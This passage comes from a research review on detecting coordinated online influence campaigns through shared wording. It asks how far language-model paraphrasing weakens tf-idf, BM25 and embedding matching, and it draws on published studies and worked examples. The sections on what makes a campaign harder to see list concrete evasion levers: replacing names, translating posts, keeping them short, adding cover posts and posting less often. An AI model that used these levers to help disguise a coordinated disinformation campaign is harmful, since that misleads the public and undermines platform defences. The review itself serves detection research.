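### Campaigns the detector has not seen

A classifier trained on removed accounts may have learned only the habits of those operators. Vargas and colleagues tested this with ten campaigns and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, computer security academics, and random users. Politicians of the same party coordinate openly, which makes them a harder comparison than random users.

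The classifier used a whole group's activity over a day or a week rather than classifying single accounts. Its inputs were counts from six networks, such as how many accounts took part and how large the biggest cluster was. One network was based on text and connected two accounts only if they posted identical wording, ignoring links, within a minute of each other.

The table gives the weekly results. Recall is the share of campaign activity that the classifier flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

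| Campaigns in the test | Campaigns among the training groups | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 in 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same as in training | 1 in 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New | 1 in 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| New | 1 in 10 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

New campaigns made up a third of the test cases in the third row and a ninth in the last row, so flagging every case would have given precisions of 0.33 and 0.11. The classifier had higher precision in both rows, but more than two-thirds of its alarms in the last row were false.

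Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which ordinary communities most often set off false alarms. Three had an obvious cause. Members of Congress were reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address and, later that month, to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers could not explain the other seven days, which had little coordinated activity of any kind.

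The classifier was more likely to label a group a campaign when many of its accounts posted identical text. A large network of retweets within the group usually pointed to an ordinary community, because colleagues retweet each other. But campaigns changed their habits. A Saudi operation posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and relied on shared links and hashtags instead. A detector trained to look for its copied text would have lost track of it even without any paraphrasing.

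*Inductive detection of Influence Operations via Graph Learning* (2023) describes a method that had more success with unfamiliar operations. It was trained and tested across operations from Russia, China and Iran, and it carried over well from one country's accounts to another's. The method used signs in the content and the network that were not specific to any one operation. The comparison with Vargas and colleagues is not exact, however, because they also had to tell campaigns from legislators who coordinate in public.

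In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on posts rather than comparing accounts with each other. The posts came from known Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan operations aimed at the United States and, for contrast, from ordinary and politically engaged Americans. The classifiers used features of the posts' content, such as their length and the sites they linked to. The data covered late 2015 to 2019 and, according to Inverse's *How to tell a bot from a human*, totalled 7.2 million posts on Twitter and Reddit. The researchers repeated five prediction tasks month by month. The Venezuelan operation was the easiest to recognise and the Russian one the hardest.

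This approach can detect a post that isn't copied from another, as long as it resembles what the same operation wrote earlier. Someone must first identify recent campaign posts, and the researchers told Princeton SPIA (2020) that the combination of features that gives a campaign away changes over time and between campaigns. Campaign accounts were also far more common in these tests than on a real platform. Smith and colleagues put the ratio at between one campaign account for every 2 ordinary ones and one for every 25.

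### Wording across borders

Pantè and colleagues applied tf-idf to words and compared the result with that for organic accounts, to test whether different governments' operations work together. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, published in 2023, had argued that they do, based on replies, mentions and reposts between accounts of different states. It covered 23 operations and 84,262 accounts but had no control group.

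The new study covered 26 campaigns from 16 countries. To build the text network, the researchers combined each account's original posts, removed hashtags, mentions and links, and compared accounts by their individual words, weighted by tf-idf. Other networks used reposted tweets, web domains, hashtags and fast reposts, and two more recorded direct replies and retweets.

For each pair of states, they collected all the links between one state's campaign accounts and the other's, and did the same for the matching control accounts. They then compared the two sets with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. They ran 197 tests and ruled out most pairs immediately because the campaign accounts did not score higher than the controls. The few remaining pairs came from retweets, replies and shared reposts, and none came from wording.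 None of these pairs was close to significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.39.

The resemblance between Russia, China and Iran in the country-level totals was not evidence of a joint plan, because ordinary people who discussed the same subjects were just as alike.

The result does not rule out cooperation that left no trace in these data, and control accounts were available for only some of the known operations. The researchers looked only at links that crossed a border, so the result also does not cover accounts run by the same state, which are the most likely to share a script.

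### A government tool

At least one government office used shared wording to look for coordination. The State Department's *Text Similarity Analysis* (2024), a two-page description on the website of the technology news outlet FedScoop, explains a tool that groups similar posts or articles and draws a network of their authors. It does not name the office responsible, but the State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) lists a "Text Similarity" capability that works the same way under the Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation abroad. FedScoop's *How the Global Engagement Center hopes to fight deepfakes abroad*, based on other records from the centre, reported that its funding would run out at the end of 2024 unless Congress acted.

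The analyst chooses between a bag of words and word embeddings, then sets a cutoff for cosine similarity. Texts with similarity above the cutoff go into the same group, and two authors get a link weighted by the number of similar texts they published. The description includes no step that gives rare words more weight, so the bag-of-words option seems to use plain counts.

The State Department illustrates the choice between plain word counts and embeddings with three sentences: "Russia is bombing Ukraine" (A), "Russia continues bombing the Ukraine region" (B) and "Russia is attacking the Donbas region" (C). With plain counts, A and B share three words and score 0.61. A and C share only "Russia" and "is" and score 0.41. B and C score 0.50, partly because both contain "the". Embeddings would give all three pairs a very high score, according to the description.

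The tool groups texts through chains of matches. With a cutoff of 0.50, all three sentences end up together because A and C both match B, although they do not match each other. A loose cutoff can therefore put a long chain of posts about one war into a single group. The tool's description lists only computing time and memory as limitations and gives no error rates. It presents the tool only as a help in identifying "potential coordination", which an analyst then examines.

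### How strong the signal was

The best evidence that campaigns used to copy text comes from Twitter's full archive of removed accounts. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, found that on average 74 per cent of the accounts in a campaign either posted the same tweet as another member or reposted a tweet that another member had also reposted. The researchers attribute this to the way campaigns are organised, because organisers cannot watch everyone they hire, and an employee with a quota has little reason to write something new when copying will fill it.

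That figure combines copied wording with shared reposts, so wording alone would account for less. It also comes from accounts that Twitter caught, which probably copied more than those it missed.

Before paraphrasing became easy, shared wording was a useful but uneven signal of coordination. It worked very well on the Cuban accounts and poorly on the Chinese ones, and across six countries it was about as good as shared links or reposts. The analyst's method also mattered, since pruning weak connections and ranking by centrality gave very different results on the same kind of text network. The signal also depended on operators reusing the same wording, and some had already begun to vary theirs.

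Luceri and colleagues used embeddings, Vargas and colleagues required identical text, and Pantè and colleagues compared vocabulary only between states. None of them measured how well tf-idf on words separates one operation's accounts from organic users, so their scores cannot be used as a baseline for how much paraphrasing weakens that method.

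## What rewriting does to a word-overlap score

Applying the formula to the charity story gives a first estimate of the loss. On Tuesday, one of the ten accounts writes that the charity is redirecting humanitarian trucks at the border. The post keeps the charity's name and "border" from Monday's sentence and adds three new terms.

| Term in Tuesday's post | Posts that contain it | Weight | Weight squared | Also in Monday's sentence |
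|---|---|---|---|---|
| the charity's name | 10 | 6.91 | 47.72 | yes |
| redirecting | 20 | 6.21 | 38.62 | no |
| trucks | 200 | 3.91 | 15.30 | no |
| border | 500 | 3.00 | 8.97 | yes |
| humanitarian | 500 | 3.00 | 8.97 | no |

The squared weights add up to 119.59, against 121.82 for Monday's sentence. Only the shared terms count towards the numerator:

sim = (47.72 + 8.97) / (√121.82 × √119.59) = 56.69 / 120.70 = 0.47

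The ordinary news post in the earlier example also shared two of its five terms with Monday's sentence, but it scored only 0.15 because those terms were "border" and "aid". Here the charity's name alone accounts for 84 per cent of the numerator.

Now suppose the campaign never names the charity. Monday's sentence says "charity", Tuesday's post says "agency", and each word occurs in 200 posts. The squared weights fall to 89.41 and 87.18, and the posts share only "border":

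sim = 8.97 / (√89.41 × √87.18) = 8.97 / 88.29 = 0.10

The news post would score 0.17 against this version of Monday's sentence, so an unrelated report now scores closer to the original than the rewritten copy does.

Names usually survive rewriting because they have no synonyms. A writer can replace "convoys" with "trucks", but a post meant to make readers distrust a charity has to name it. Names of obscure organisations are also rare, so they get the highest weights.

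Whether a rewritten post counts as a match can depend on a single word. Tuesday's post falls below the tf-idf cutoff of 0.6 that Antonakaki and Ioannidis use. It would have scored 0.63 if the writer had kept "convoys" instead of writing "trucks", and 0.79 if they had kept "diverted". Antonakaki and Ioannidis also count pairs of neighbouring words, and rewriting breaks up most of these. If each post has four such pairs, each pair occurs in ten posts, and the two posts share none, counting these pairs lowers the score from 0.47 to 0.18.

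If a campaign puts the name in 1,000 of the 10,000 posts, the name gets no more weight than "aid", which also weakens the signal. The single-word score falls to 0.18, while exact copies would still score 1.

### Words that software could not replace

Web spammers were rewording text automatically long before they had language models. Links from many pages can raise a site's rank in search results, but search engines penalise duplicate pages, so spammers bought "spinning" software, which replaces words in an article with synonyms from a dictionary. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) examines a popular program called The Best Spinner, which changed words often enough to break up the four-word runs that many duplicate detectors compared.

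The researchers extracted the program's dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms and used it to divide each article into words the program could replace and words it could not, which they called immutables. Immutables made up only about 6 per cent of an average article. The researchers then measured the Jaccard similarity of two articles, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

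The test used a 482-word article about mobile advertising. The program produced five versions of it under each of 16 settings. Five unrelated articles served as a comparison.

| Items compared | Versions of one article | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of four words | 21% to 61% | 20% |
| Immutables | 75% to 98% | 28% |

Comparing runs of four words could not distinguish the rewritten versions from unrelated articles under the heaviest settings, but comparing immutables separated the two groups under every setting. In another test on 600 articles, the immutables method matched every rewritten version to its source. When the researchers applied it to pages from wikis that spammers had targeted in December 2012, it classed 36 per cent of the valid pages as spun.

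Tf-idf works in a similar way when it gives a charity's name the highest weight, but social media posts are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues discarded pages with fewer than 50 words and ignored articles with fewer than two immutables, because one shared word was too little evidence. Tuesday's post would fail both tests. Their method also depended on the program's dictionary, 94 per cent of which was the same after 138 days. A language model has no such list, so an analyst has to guess which words the model will leave unchanged.

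### How alike one model's rewrites are

A language model generates text in small pieces, picking each one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. If an operator gives one model the same message and instructions for every account, all the rewrites start from the same probabilities, so the most likely substitutes recur. For example, if the model replaces "diverted" with "redirecting" 60 per cent of the time, "rerouting" 30 per cent and "siphoning" 10 per cent, two rewrites will use the same verb 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 per cent of the time.

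Tuesday's posts can therefore resemble each other more than they resemble Monday's. Suppose another account also writes "redirecting" and keeps the name and "border", but uses "vehicles" (which appears in 200 posts) and "relief" (which appears in 500). Each of the two rewrites scores 0.47 against Monday's sentence, but they score 0.80 against each other. An analyst who searches only for rewordings of a known text would miss the closer match between the rewrites.

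Training can make a model's wording more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research which found that people who rate answers tend to prefer those to which the untuned model already gave a high probability, even when other answers are equally correct. Training on these ratings then favours conventional answers. This narrowing is not inevitable, since some models in the paper's own experiments produced more varied text than the human writing they were meant to match. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data.

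In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to each model 50 times and compared the answers using sentence embeddings. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of their answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

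Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of answers to different requests, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these also scored above 0.8. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

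Embeddings mainly capture meaning, which the accounts in a campaign share by design. Shared wording is more relevant to tf-idf. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured similarity in both meaning and wording in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, using at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests. The table gives average similarities, including two standard measures of shared wording. BLEU counts the short word sequences two texts share, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

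| Measure | Same model, same request | Different models, same request | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.105 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.264 | 0.178 | 0.090 |
| BLEU | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.008 |

Two answers from one model have nearly the same meaning by the embedding measure but share only a modest amount of wording. They still share far more than random pairs do, and by BLEU they share more than twice as much as answers from different models do. Accounts that all use one model should therefore be easier to link by wording than accounts that use several. The answers compared here were free responses to open questions. Rewriting a given sentence leaves less room for variation, so rewrites probably overlap more.

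Newer models may make this difference larger. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that outputs had become less diverse over three years of releases, but they measured this with embeddings. Qiu and colleagues also found that models were converging when measured with embeddings, while their wording drifted slightly apart.

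A model's habits show up across topics too. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million words written by various models with eight million written by people. Distinct four-word sequences made up 69 per cent of all such sequences in the model text and 89 per cent in the human text. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and the people 870 times. Phrases like this would add little to a tf-idf score, because cleaning usually removes such common words.

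In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. The text soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings rather than moving steadily further from the original. Each version closely resembled the one two steps earlier, with an average similarity between 0.60 and 0.86 for six of the models in English, on a scale where 1 means identical. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched between four models during the sequence, which suggests that different models favour some of the same wordings. In a campaign, however, each account would more likely rewrite the original once.

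### Many weak matches

An account posts more than once, so an analyst does not have to rely on one pair of posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran their planted campaigns for two weeks, with each channel pushing the message either four times a day or once, which makes 56 or 14 messages. Suppose that two accounts' versions of a message pass the similarity cutoff with a probability of only 0.1, and that the messages are independent. The chance that n messages produce no match at all is

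P(no match) = (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

When paraphrasing hides 90 per cent of the matching posts, a pair of accounts has a 0.3 per cent chance of showing no match over 56 messages and a 23 per cent chance over 14. Even at one message a day, about 35 of the 45 pairs among ten accounts would match at least once on average.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Accounts may have lasting styles, so that pairs with similar styles match often and other pairs hardly ever do. A campaign may also repeat a few claims, and two accounts that word a claim differently once may do so every time. In the table, the average chance of a match stays at 0.1, and only the dependence between matches changes.

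| Chance that a pair of accounts never matches | 14 messages | 56 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every message is independent | 23% | 0.3% |
| Half of the pairs match with probability 0.19, the other half with 0.01 | 46% | 28% |
| Each claim appears seven times, and a pair matches on all seven or none | 81% | 43% |

In every row, the average number of matches per pair is 1.4 for 14 messages and 5.6 for 56. Dependence concentrates those matches in fewer pairs, which makes some pairs easier to find and leaves others with no link. The 0.3 per cent figure is therefore too low for a campaign whose accounts have distinct styles or repeat themselves.

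The pairs are also not independent. If account A's wording resembles B's, and B's resembles C's, then A's probably resembles C's, so 45 pairs provide less evidence than 45 independent observations would.

Silva and colleagues tested whether adding up weak evidence works in practice, using reposts, hashtags and links instead of words. Their shuffling method gives a chance probability for each pair of accounts and each trace. They scored each account either by multiplying these probabilities across traces and partners or by keeping only the smallest. Multiplying gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.75 over nine state operations, against 0.63 for the smallest probability alone. For one of the Iranian operations, multiplying scored 0.34, which is worse than guessing, while the smallest probability scored 0.54. The ordinary accounts there must have built up more weak similarities than the campaign accounts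 did. Silva and colleagues point out that traces and partners are not independent, so the products can rank accounts but are not true probabilities.

### What makes a campaign harder to see

A pair of accounts stands out only if it matches more often than organic pairs do, and several things can narrow that gap.

Comparisons between short posts are less reliable. If an account changes only "diverted" to "redirecting" in Monday's five-term sentence, the score is 0.68. In a post with just the charity's name, "diverted" and "aid", the same change gives 0.58, which is below the cutoff of 0.6. Short posts also create false matches. If two strangers write "aid at the border" and "border aid", their posts have the same two terms after cleaning and score 1. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) therefore drops texts of fewer than four words, as Luceri and colleagues did on Twitter,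 but this also removes any short posts by the campaign.

Fewer accounts form fewer pairs that could match. Twenty accounts form 190 pairs, ten form 45 and five form 10. Antonakaki and Ioannidis score a channel by its five strongest links. In a campaign of five, each channel has only four partners, so at least one of its five links must come from outside the campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis adjust the number of matches for how much the channels post, so cover posts, the ordinary posts that hide an account's purpose, weaken the links. In their planted campaigns, each channel published ten cover posts a day, or 140 over two weeks.

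| Narrative posts per channel | Expected matches | Link weight without cover posts | Link weight with cover posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5.6 | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

The two newsrooms in the earlier example had a link of 0.05. Both campaigns would rank above them without cover posts but below them with cover posts, so a campaign can be hard to find even when it almost certainly produces some matches. In later tests on Telegram data, campaigns that posted once a day were also much harder to pick out.

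Translation removes the overlap completely when the two languages use different scripts. An English post and its Russian translation have no words in common, and even the charity's name is usually spelled in the other alphabet, so tf-idf gives 0. If five of the ten accounts write in English and five in Russian, 25 of the 45 pairs can never match on words, which leaves each account with four possible partners instead of nine. Multilingual embeddings avoid this problem.

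Breaking news makes organic accounts look coordinated. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's data published 10,201 messages about the conflict, roughly ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. Ten times as many posts in a time window make about a hundred times as many pairs, any of which could share wording by coincidence.

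The posts are also more alike, because every outlet reports the same places, names and casualty figures. Suppose a missile hits a small town, and 100 of a week's 10,000 posts mention it. The town's name gets a weight of 4.61, the same as "convoys", even though people who have never been in contact are using it. If those 100 posts are among 1,000 published in one morning, and the analyst calculates idf from that morning alone, the weight falls to 2.30. The name of an invented charity that only the campaign mentions would keep a much higher weight.

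Very active accounts look alike by chance even without a shared news event. In the Cuban hashtag data, Silva and colleagues found a median chance similarity of about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 each.

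## Experiments on posts rewritten by language models

The scores for Tuesday's posts depend on a guess about which words a rewriter keeps. Several research teams have had language models reword real sentences and compared the results with the originals, though few were studying coordinated campaigns.

### How many words a paraphrase keeps

The most direct count of words shared between originals and paraphrases comes from neuroscience. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, studied which features of a sentence help a language model predict activity in a reader's brain. For one test, they had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each of 627 English sentences, which were 5 to 20 words long, and kept the one closest in length to the original. On average, 46 per cent of the words overlapped, with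 a range of 5 to 100 per cent. The researchers edited 111 of the paraphrases by hand because the length, meaning or pronouns had drifted, so the average partly reflects their edits.

One of the original sentences reads "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". The paraphrase reads "conserving regional vegetation that provides pollen is of the utmost importance for beekeepers". The two share three words out of thirteen, including the stop words "is" and "that". Cleaning leaves seven words in the original and eight in the paraphrase, and only "pollen" matches exactly. If all words have equal weight, the cosine is 1/√(7 × 8), or 0.13. Many analysts also apply stemming, which cuts off word endings so that "conserve" and "conserving" become one term. "Beekeeper" then matches too, and the cosine rises to 0.40. A paraphrase with an overlap of 46 per cent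 can therefore have a high or a low tf-idf score, depending on which words it keeps and how the analyst cleans the text.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, looked for copypasta in about 690,000 tweets with the hashtags of two American campaigns. #StopTheSteal spread the false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, and #Plandemic spread the false claim that an elite was using the COVID-19 virus for profit and power. They counted tweets as copies of each other if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.9. GPT-3.5 then wrote ten new versions of the copied tweets and left the hashtags in place, which helps any measure that counts hashtags as terms.

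The new versions had 44 per cent more lexical diversity than the copies and about 7 per cent less semantic similarity. Lexical diversity here is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, and semantic similarity is the cosine between embeddings. The 44 per cent presumably describes sets of tweets taken together, because a single tweet rarely repeats a word, so its ratio is already close to 1 and cannot rise that much. Even for longer texts, rewriting changes the ratio much less. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared research abstracts with text from two language models and reports a ratio of 0.770 for the originals, 0.745 for one model and 0.834 for the other.

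If the 44 per cent rise is in the ratio of different words to total words, it is hard to convert into an overlap between versions. Ten identical tweets of 20 different words contain 20 different words among 200, a ratio of 0.10. A 44 per cent rise would bring that to about 29 different words, so the ten versions would still use nearly the same vocabulary. A set that already had 100 different words among 200 would need 44 new ones for the same rise. The ratio also does not show how many words any two versions share, which the tf-idf cosine depends on.

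The examples that Dash and colleagues print are more informative. One original is a false tweet about the dangers of a vaccine, and all three rewrites contain "vaccine", "virus", "blood", "clots", "strokes", "heart", "attacks", "blindness" and "death", in that order. The original has five of these nine words in the same form, or seven after stemming. Its rarest terms, "thrombosis" and "embolism", are missing from all three rewrites, which use "blood clots" instead. The rewrites therefore share more wording with each other than with the original, as in the invented example of "redirecting" and "diverted".

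Dash and colleagues also showed the tweets to 1,200 Americans. Compared with a control group, those who saw the rewritten versions thought that more people agreed with the campaigns' broad claims. Exact copies had no significant effect, but the difference between rewrites and copies was not significant either.

### Sorting pairs by spelling, meaning and language

The French state agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign information manipulation, has tested a method for recognising rewritten posts. In *Unmasking information manipulation*, Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023) describe three ways to measure the distance between two posts, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

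- The spelling distance is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer post.
- The meaning distance is arccos(c)/π, where c is the cosine between the posts' embeddings.
- The language distance is 0 if the posts are in the same language and 1 if they are not.

A pair of posts with a spelling distance below 0.31 counts as copypasta. If the spelling distance is 0.31 or more but the meaning distance is below 0.33 (a cosine above about 0.51), the pair is a rewording when the languages match and a translation when they differ. Every other pair is "no match".

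Suppose Monday's full sentence was "The charity diverted aid convoys at the border", which has 39 letters without spaces. A second account puts "Breaking" in front, adding eight letters. The distance is then 8/47, or 0.17, so the pair is copypasta. In Tuesday's version, the charity is redirecting humanitarian trucks at the border. The spelling distance is above 0.4, so the pair can count only as a rewording, provided the embeddings are close enough.

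The printed formula for the spelling distance, 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer post), is a similarity, so it gives 1 for an exact copy and 0.83 for the "Breaking" version. With a cutoff of "below 0.31", the test would reject exact copies and count posts with almost nothing in common as copypasta. The formulas for two of the alternative measures have the same problem. Richard and colleagues say the cutoff allows changes to at most 31 per cent of the letters, so they almost certainly computed a distance and misprinted the formula.

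To test the method, the researchers took 100 short texts from each of three collections: English tweets about disasters, French book reviews and Huffington Post headlines. For each text, ChatGPT made ten lightly altered copies and ten rewordings, and the translation service DeepL made ten translations. Pairing each original with its new versions gave 3,000 pairs of each kind. Another 3,000 pairs, each of two texts drawn at random from the same collection, served as controls.

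Five methods of comparing strings were tested on telling copypasta from rewording. Gzip is a file compressor, and similar texts take up less space when compressed together. Ratcliff–Obershelp, which the White Helmets study used, searches for matching runs of characters. The last two methods count pairs of neighbouring words or letters. The times are for comparing all pairs among 1,000 messages.

| Measure | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall | Time |
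|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 0.976 | 94.1% | 94.0% | 34 minutes |
| Edit distance | 0.972 | 93.4% | 93.3% | 3 minutes |
| Ratcliff–Obershelp | 0.969 | 93.8% | 93.6% | 7.5 hours |
| Word pairs | 0.961 | 92.3% | 91.8% | 12 minutes |
| Letter pairs | 0.939 | 90.4% | 90.0% | 41 minutes |

The first three were equally accurate within the margin of error, and Richard and colleagues chose edit distance for its speed.

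The table compares how well the measures separated light copies from rewordings, so a measure did well if it gave the rewordings a large distance from their originals. No string measure had to tell a rewording from an unrelated post, so the table is not evidence that string measures can find rewritten posts. The results show that ChatGPT usually changed more than 31 per cent of the letters, but not whether the remaining words were enough to recognise the source. Tf-idf was not among the five measures.

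The Universal Sentence Encoder, a multilingual embedding model from Google, separated matching pairs (copies, rewordings and translations) from unrelated control pairs with a precision and recall of 99.2 per cent. OpenAI's ADA-002 reached 95.2 per cent on both, mainly because it scored the similarity of translations about halfway between that of rewordings and unrelated pairs. The full method, which combined Google's encoder with edit distance, correctly classified more than 98 per cent of the controls and translations, and more than 93 per cent of the copies and rewordings. Some of the errors were pairs that a person could reasonably have put in either class. These scores use the cutoffs that worked best on the same pairs, so scores on new data would probably be lower.

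### Rewording in a Venezuelan network

Richard and colleagues then applied the method to accounts that Twitter had removed for promoting the Venezuelan government's narratives. From January to June 2021, 249 of the accounts published 67,684 posts, mostly in Spanish. Removing retweets left 39,514 posts, and then removing posts with fewer than 30 letters left 21,071, from 239 accounts.

That many posts form about 220 million pairs. If 1 per cent of unrelated pairs passed the cutoff, the analysts would have had more than two million false matches. They therefore tightened the meaning cutoff from 0.33 to 0.2, which raised the required cosine from 0.51 to 0.81, and ignored matches within a single account.

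The method linked 2,159 posts by 177 accounts. The links included 9,381 cases of copypasta, 7,887 translations and 1,047 rewordings (about 6 per cent). Nearly half of the reworded tweets promoted the television series *The Walking Dead*, and many of the others supported a candidate for governor in Mexico.

The accounts fell into two main clusters. One had 17 accounts, which all duplicated each other's posts and used copypasta and translation to defend Alex Saab, a businessman close to the Venezuelan government. The other had 152 accounts and used copypasta and rewording for beer advertising, Mexican politics and the television series. The 17 accounts were all created between 4 and 9 May 2021, posted at fixed hours and had no followers, which supports the link between them.

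The run has no organic accounts for comparison, so it gives no false-positive rate. Fans of a television series also post similar remarks under the same hashtag on the night of an episode, and the method could flag them because Richard and colleagues kept hashtags in the text. They chose the stricter cutoff partly because it still found every group that an earlier investigation of the same accounts had identified. The rewording dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The result shows that the method can sort a real campaign's posts by technique, but the synthetic set is the only model-written text it has been tested on.

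### Searching for the source of a paraphrase

Search engines offer a different test. The researcher stores a collection of texts, rewrites one of them and checks whether the search returns the original. Most of these studies use BM25, a ranking formula that builds on tf-idf:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(w) × (k + 1) × tf(w, d) / (k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) + tf(w, d))

The sum runs over the words w in the query q. |d| is the length of the stored text d, L is the average length in the collection, and k and b are constants. With k at 0.9 and a text of average length, a word's weight is multiplied by 1 if it occurs once, by 1.31 if it occurs twice, and never by more than 1.9. Hardly any word occurs twice in a short post, so BM25 gives high scores to posts that share rare words, much as tf-idf does.

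In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) stored answers of about 300 tokens (word pieces) that three language models had given to the same questions. They then used a separate model to paraphrase the answers. They set each method's cutoff so that it wrongly matched 1 per cent of human-written answers. With 9,000 stored answers and the heaviest paraphrasing, BM25 found 94 to 96 per cent of the paraphrases, depending on which model had written the original answer, and an embedding method found 75 to 85 per cent.

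The reason is probably that the stored texts were so similar. When the collection held only GPT-2's answers, the embedding method found 87.7 per cent of the heavy paraphrases and BM25 found 97.8 per cent. Adding the other two models' answers to the same questions lowered these figures to 75.4 and 95.2 per cent. Answers to the same question have similar meanings, so they are hard to tell apart by their embeddings, but their wording still differs. Posts about one news event pose the same problem.

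Paraphrases of short texts are harder to find, however. In a collection of two million texts, BM25 found fewer than 25 per cent of the paraphrases when the query had 20 tokens, and its success rate rose with query length until about 50 tokens. Tuesday's post about the charity has fewer than 20 tokens.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) comes closest to repeating such a test with a recent model. It used GPT-5.4 to reword 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words, each from one of 10,000 educational web pages, and tested whether five search methods could identify the source page.

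| Method | Correct page ranked first |
|---|---|
| Identical runs of four words | 65.5% |
| Runs of four words, allowing similar words (first version) | 74.5% |
| BM25 | 82.8% |
| Runs of four words, allowing similar, added or missing words | 84.3% |
| The same, with more weight for rare words | 85.8% |

GPT-5.4 is far newer than the model that Dash and colleagues used, yet nearly two-thirds of its rewordings kept enough four-word runs for the search to find the page. The spinning software that web spammers bought in 2014 broke up more of these runs at its heaviest settings. Adding weight for rare words gave the best result, which supports the reasoning behind tf-idf. But the test overstates how well all five methods work, because each stored page contained many other words on its subject that could match the reworded sentence, and few of the other 9,999 pages would have covered the same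 subject. The test did not include sentence embeddings.

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to alter tweets that fact-checkers had already dealt with, then measured how well BM25 and 11 embedding models still found the right fact-check. One of the two datasets matches tweets to short verified claims, and the other matches them to full articles. The table shows the change in BM25's mean average precision over its top 20 results, in percentage points.

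| Change to the tweet | Short verified claims | Full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrite, fewest changes | −0.8 | +2.6 |
| Model rewrite, most changes | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| One name replaced | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −19.2 |
| Misspellings and slang, most changes | −15.0 | −11.9 |

General rewriting barely affected BM25. On full articles, 8 of the 11 embedding models lost more than BM25 did from the most heavily changed rewrites. Replacing every name did much more damage, as one would expect if matching depends mostly on names. NV-Embed-v2, one of the strongest embedding models, lost only 0.3 points from name replacement on the short claims but 13.0 on the articles.

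These are changes from each method's own starting point, so they do not show which method found more fact-checks overall. The search compared each rewrite with a fact-checker's text, not with the original tweet. The fact-checker's text already used different words from the tweet, so BM25 had been relying on names and other specific terms even before the rewriting. Some rewrites improved the search, perhaps because they brought an informal tweet closer to a fact-checker's vocabulary.

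### Whether one model wrote both texts

The wording of the search query also affects which texts come up. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human-written texts and GPT-4 rewrite the search queries. With human-written queries, tf-idf, BM25 and two other word-based methods ranked the human-written texts higher. With GPT-4's queries, the same methods tended to rank Llama's versions higher. Models from two different companies evidently tend to use some of the same words. In one collection, "situated" and "typically" became much more common after Llama's rewriting, while "biggest" and "mostly" became rarer. An analyst who searches with a campaign's human-written original may therefore find other human-written posts on the subject ahead of the rewrites, and could find more of the rewrites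 by searching with one of them.

Qiu and colleagues' averages showed that outputs from two different models still share less wording than outputs from the same model. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) tested a related problem, recognising from a chatbot's answers that somebody had copied its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The table gives the ROC-AUC on two sets of test questions.

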